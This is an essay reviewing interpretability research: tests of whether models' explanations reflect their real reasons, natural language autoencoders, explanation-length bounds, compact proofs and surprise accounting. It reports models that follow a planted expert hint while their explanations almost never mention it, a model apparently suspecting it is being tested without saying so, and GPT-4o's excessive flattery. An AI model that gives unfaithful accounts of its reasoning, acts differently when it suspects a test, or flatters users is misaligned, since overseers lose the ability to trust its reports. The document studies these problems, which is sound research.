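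If comparing outputs isn't enough, researchers have to look at the computation that produces the explanation. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) sets out what they would need to find there. The experiment introduces a known cause by beginning a multiple-choice question with a sentence reporting that a domain expert chose a particular option, which is always wrong. The model answers and then has to explain its choice.

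In three small models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The explanations attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases for three of the study's four models and in 6.4% for the fourth. The expert's opinion may play no part in the computation that writes the explanation, or it may influence that computation without appearing in the text, and reading more explanations cannot distinguish these two causes of the omission.

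Eftekharizadeh argues that the usual internal evidence cannot tell us either. Researchers might find a few components that carry most of the effect, or show that activations from the answering run alter the explanation when they patch them in. They might also find a direction in the activations that reveals which option the expert chose. Each of these could happen even if the explanation made no use of the expert's choice, since almost any foreign activation disturbs a run somewhat. The proposal is to repeat each intervention with the identity of the cause removed, and to count only the difference:

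specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control

In the strongest result, a direction in one model predicted the expert's choice very well (R² of 0.95), and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a comparable random direction. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and fitted a new direction in the same way, intervening on that direction produced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the expert had chosen.

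No method passed its control in the three main models. The fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions changed its activations by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh concludes that a link between the cause and the explanation is "not established". A link may still exist, because the cause could have acted by a route the experiment did not test.

### Putting activations into words

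Another approach bypasses the model's account of itself and translates its activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of a model for this. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation, producing ĥ. Training rewards both for making ĥ close to h, and their score is the fraction of variance explained:

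FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This goal doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be attending to at that point in a text. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style.

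The descriptions can help researchers find faults in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and references to Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

The descriptions also contain many false details about the text the model is reading. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

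*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the reconstruction check is not independent of the explanation. A description can identify an activation but be wrong about what the activation does. For the loan network's unit h, a verbaliser might write "income is high and the record is clean, so the network is checking for fraud". The reconstructor can recover h = 1 from the first half alone, so the false second half need not lower the score.

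*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports an experiment that supports much of this. An autoencoder for the small model Qwen2.5-7B was first trained on deliberately false descriptions. It ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normally trained one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible given the text. Even the normally trained one made plausible claims only 7.6% of the time, down from 21% before the reconstruction training. Most of the useful information may be in the part of the description that quotes the last token, which even the false descriptions usually got right.

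Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. When every initial description ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the demand disappeared within the first 12% of reconstruction training. Because it was the same every time, it used up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so it can survive training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' best defence is that editing a description can change what the model does. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another test, changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a rule that rewarded even numbers made the model more likely to give the odd number that the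 user had asked for.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts these results but argues that the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. That seems correct, and it fits the researchers' own advice to treat the descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other methods.

The dispute matters most for claims that are hardest to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to detect when Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested but does not say so. Signs of suspicion became more common when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and tended to become rarer when they made the prompts more realistic. The objection is that a state that only registers artificial-looking prompts might respond the same way, so these checks do not show that the model believes it is being tested.

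Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the descriptions help predict a model's behaviour. An AI agent judged whether a given edit to a prompt would change the behaviour, using either the conversation alone or the conversation together with descriptions of the activations. The descriptions did not improve the agent's predictions for either of the two models studied, and neither did two other tools for reading activations. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour. But among the edits that did change the behaviour, they stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

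## How much an explanation can leave out

The descriptions in words that researchers get from a network's activations lose part of what the activations contain, and any explanation shorter than its subject risks the same. The loan network shows what each extra fact is worth:

| Rule | Facts it uses | Wrong decisions out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Always approve | 0 | 3 |
| Approve if there is a guarantor | 1 | 1 |
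| Approve if income is high or there is a guarantor | 2 | 1 |
| The full rule, (A and B) or C | 3 | 0 |

No rule about two facts makes fewer than one mistake, so a second fact gains nothing until the third joins it.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns this trade between length and error into a definition. The explanation complexity of a model f at error δ is the length of the shortest explanation g whose error is at most δ:

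κ(δ) = min { K(g) : E(f, g) ≤ δ }

E(f, g) measures how far g's outputs are from f's. K(g) is the Kolmogorov complexity of g, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If we count facts instead of bits, the loan network's explanation complexity is 0 at an error of 3/8, 1 at an error of 1/8, and 3 at an error of 0.

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and a short program is not always easy to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression but doubt that a zip file gives more understanding than the original file.

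Rao also argues that beyond some length, each extra bit reduces the error by no more than the bit before it. This is only weakly reassuring, because that length could be the length of a perfect explanation, which leaves no error to reduce. Before that point, an addition can reduce the error by more than the one before it, as the loan network's third fact does.

### A lower limit on length

Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that deals with compression that loses detail. The rate R(δ) is the smallest number of bits from which somebody can reconstruct a message with an error of at most δ. Rao applies it to explanations:

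κ(δ) ≥ R(δ) − c

The constant c depends on the programming language, and E here is the average error over a known distribution of inputs.

The theory normally assumes that messages come from a random source. A single trained network is not a random source, so in its case R(δ) is little more than another name for the shortest adequate description. The bound becomes informative when we consider a whole family of models. Suppose there are N equally common inputs, and somebody fixes the decision for each by tossing a fair coin. For error rates up to one half,

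R(δ) = N[1 − H(δ)], where H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

The formula comes from counting how many explanations are needed to cover every possible rule. There are 2^N possible rules, and one explanation can be within δ of at most 2^(N·H(δ)) of them. Covering them all therefore takes at least 2^(N[1 − H(δ)]) explanations, and it takes N[1 − H(δ)] bits to specify which one applies.

With eight yes-or-no facts, N is 256. A perfect explanation of a typical coin-toss rule takes about 256 bits. An explanation that is wrong 10% of the time takes at least about 136 bits, and one that is wrong 25% of the time takes about 48.

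Rao makes the stronger claim that, for such rules, any explanation noticeably shorter than the full table gets at least a quarter of the decisions wrong. This cannot be right, because copying three quarters of the table and answering "refuse" for the rest would be wrong only about one time in eight.

Rules generated by coin tosses are the hardest to compress because they have no regularities. A network that does well on new inputs must have learned some regularities, so the bound for random rules does not establish how long the network's explanation has to be.

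### Shorter explanations for smaller regions

A global explanation also explains every smaller region. If we judge explanations by their worst error, the best local explanation of a given length is therefore at least as accurate as the best global one, and often much more accurate. For example, the rule about income and record makes no errors near the applicant (1,1,0), but it does make errors across all eight applicants.

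When the features are continuous, an explanation can be much shorter if it covers only a small region of the input space. Suppose a model has d features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and its output changes at a rate of at most L. We can explain it to within an error of δ by dividing the input space into small cubes and listing one output for each. The number of cubes grows roughly as (L/δ)^d, which is exponential in the number of features. With ten features, a region a tenth as wide in every direction needs only one ten-billionth as many cubes.

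Rao makes the stronger claim that a local explanation within radius r takes only about log(Lr/δ) bits. The proof works if r is at most δ/L, because the output then changes so little that one number describes it across the whole region. For larger regions, the proof uses a program that looks up an output for each small part of the region, but it does not count the bits needed to store those outputs. There may be about (Lr/δ)^d outputs, so the explanation's length can still grow exponentially with d.

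Short local explanations can still be hard to find, as Bassan and colleagues' results on sufficient sets showed.

### Whether a perfect explanation is the model itself

At zero error, explanation complexity equals the model's Kolmogorov complexity, so no perfect explanation is shorter than the shortest program that computes the same outputs. Some critics conclude that a perfect explanation would be the model itself. Gilpin and colleagues noted in 2018 that disclosing all of a network's operations and parameters always explains it completely, which is the problem of the full trace.

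In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue against explainable AI partly because its explanations must leave something out. They describe the field as using a second, simpler model to explain a black box. If the second model matched the first completely, the first would no longer be a black box and would not need this kind of explanation. They conclude that every explanation of a real black box must be unfaithful, or at least of unknown faithfulness. They recommend that experts verify a system's predictions instead, but still see a role for technical analysis of models.

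But a program that gives the same outputs as a model can be far shorter than the model's list of weights. For example, one line of arithmetic predicts nearly all of the modular addition network's answers. An explanation good enough that the model is no longer a black box has also succeeded. The argument is stronger against explanations that must reproduce every activation exactly, because these can be short only if the weights contain regularities.

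### The dispute over large models

A language model does far more than the modular addition network, which performs one simple task. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that nobody is likely to summarise such a model faithfully. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, compared with less than a kilobyte for a paragraph. If a paragraph could summarise the model faithfully, the model could probably be orders of magnitude smaller.

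Hendrycks and Hiscott add that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right. A summary drops these edge cases, which are often where the risks arise. They also cite disappointing results. For example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

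In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the view that faithful explanations of complex systems become too complex to use. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and notes that biologists have not given up. Potts accepts that current methods may not be good enough and treats this as a reason to look for better ones.

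This is a good reason to continue the research, but it does not show that the resulting explanations will be short, since biologists' explanations fill libraries. Hendrycks and Hiscott seem right that no paragraph can replace a language model, if only because the model has memorised a huge number of unrelated facts. But a paragraph is an odd length to expect for an explanation of a whole model. Researchers can explain one behaviour at a time, or write a very long explanation that people consult in parts. The point about edge cases is harder to answer, since an explanation can be accurate on average and still fail on the inputs that matter most.

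### Precision and purpose

The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob says that any interpretation of a network holds only at a given precision. For example, the rule "approve if there is a guarantor" describes the loan network at a precision of one mistake in eight.

An explanation's precision means little without a measure of error. Suppose that only one applicant in a thousand has a high income, a clean record and no guarantor. The guarantor rule then has an average error of only 0.1%, but its worst-case error, the largest on any input, is as high as it can be because the rule gives that applicant the wrong decision. An error measure could also weight mistakes by how serious they are.

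The right measure and the point at which to stop adding detail both depend on what the explanation is for. It makes sense to stop when the remaining error could no longer change what the reader will do. A broker whose clients all have guarantors can stop at the guarantor rule, because its one mistake never affects them. An auditor who wants to know how the lender treats people without guarantors needs more detail, because the mistake is about those people.

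Steering a model usually needs less precision than guaranteeing its behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single components. Researchers strengthen or suppress such a pattern, for instance to make a model more honest, and can see from the outputs whether the change worked. They do not need to know everything else the model does.

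A guarantee has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post by the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a hypothetical model whose output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect one. Somebody who understood this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

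The estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. An explanation good enough for steering could easily leave out a link between the conditions.

Potts concedes that there is no clear case yet of interpretability making a model safer. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem in its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, they did this without finding a circuit that caused the flattery. Potts suggests that anyone assessing a model's risks today should rely mainly on adversarial testing, but also invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

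### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

If length and error both matter, it would help to have a score that covers both. One approach asks how short a proof the explanation makes possible. We can prove that the loan network follows the lending rule by running it on all eight applicants. If we understand the network, three steps are enough:

1. With a guarantor, the score is at least 1 because h is never negative. This covers four applicants, so it proves an accuracy of at least 50%.
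2. Without a guarantor, and without both a high income and a clean record, h and the score are 0. This covers three more and raises the proven accuracy to 87.5%.
3. For the applicant (1,1,0), h and the score are 1, which completes the proof.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers with one attention head and no MLP layers. They trained 151 of these networks to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. They found that the head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to.

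Each of their proofs combines a general argument with a calculation C on the weights, so that for any network M of this design

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M

The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in C. Wherever the explanation leaves something unspecified, the proof must assume the values that would most reduce the network's performance. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

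| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's three pathways separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the head | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for combining two varying quantities more tightly | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Knowing how the pathways fit together makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The full explanation makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the proven accuracy much more. The networks' actual accuracy is over 99.9%, so the proven figure is lower because the proof cannot rule out some errors.

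The quality of the explanation also matters when the length of the proof stays the same. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. This assumption fits some of the 151 networks better than others, and the proven accuracy tended to be higher where it fit better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

The main obstacle is noise. When Gross and colleagues simplified several weight matrices separately, the combined error was small, but they could not rule out an error orders of magnitude larger, so their proof established almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't accumulate.

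Later work improved the explanations without removing this obstacle. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a more detailed account of networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition, gave tighter bounds at the same proof length. The paper also sets out how to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. If ε is the largest possible error at one layer, then the largest at the next is

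Kε + (error in describing the step between the layers)

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. Part of the error in each step comes from features that interact, because the proof treats each feature separately.

The researchers then trained crosscoders to avoid such interactions. In a language model with 33 million parameters, this training raised the strongest feature's share of the total feature activity at each neuron from about 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder reproduced the activations. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance of the full reconstruction, up from 10%. The bounds are informative for a single MLP layer, but they are still too loose to prove anything useful about the whole model.

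### Scoring an explanation by the surprise it removes

The Alignment Research Center supported the work on compact proofs but doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* objects that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, even when they interact only by accident. A heuristic explanation instead assumes that parts are unrelated until somebody points out a relation. For example, we can estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random.

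For one of the networks that find the largest number, a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But a heuristic estimate can be too high or too low if there is a relation that nobody has noticed, while a proven bound holds whatever the proof leaves unexplained.

Surprise accounting scores such explanations in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

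An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly guessing a coin toss counts as 1 bit. The first term counts how often something in the explanation worked out by chance. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given the explanation.

The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Both halves of the circuit receive all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations, although it looks random at first.

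| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three out of four random inputs, so the second row has 256 × log₂(1/0.75) bits remaining. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78. This pattern saves almost no bits by itself, but together with the last observation it shows that the two halves always output opposite values. One of them must therefore be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

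Under this method, if a network has memorised a set of facts, a lookup table of those facts is a good enough explanation unless another explanation has a lower total.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* applies a strict definition of full understanding to very small trained networks. An explanation is complete when its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. One network with 10 parameters has to identify the smaller of two numbers, and it fails about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation needs 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and about 22 for two pairs of coefficients that are almost exactly equal. The total is about 40 bits, which is plausibly as much optimisation as training needed to find the network.

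The next network, with 32 parameters, finds the second-largest of three numbers, and the researchers think they more or less understand it. They do not fully understand one with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten. They found that five of its 16 units track maximums, such as the largest number so far, which inspired a larger, hand-built network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other units have too many connections to separate, and the explanation does not account for the trained network's accuracy of 95.3%. By this standard it is far from complete, though many people would call the description of those five units a good partial explanation.

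### Competing with random samples

In 2025, the centre turned to a more practical test, which compares an explanation with simply running the model on random inputs. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that for every network there is an explanation, not much larger than the network, from which an algorithm can estimate the average output at least as well as sampling does. For any tolerance ε, the algorithm may take as long as running about 1/ε² samples, and its error must satisfy

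(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the outputs

An explanation could pass the test as stated by simply containing the answer. The Alignment Research Center therefore asks for the average in many randomly chosen contexts, so that one stored number is not enough. The explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network. This avoids Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection by dropping the requirement that a human be able to understand the explanation.

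The principle has worked best on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of networks with random weights by calculating how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method outperformed sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer, as a guarantee about rare inputs would require.

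Trained networks have structure that such a calculation would miss unless somebody pointed it out. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the centre has no complete account of how to describe that structure or use it in an estimate. It says that good simple examples should help a lot, but that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".
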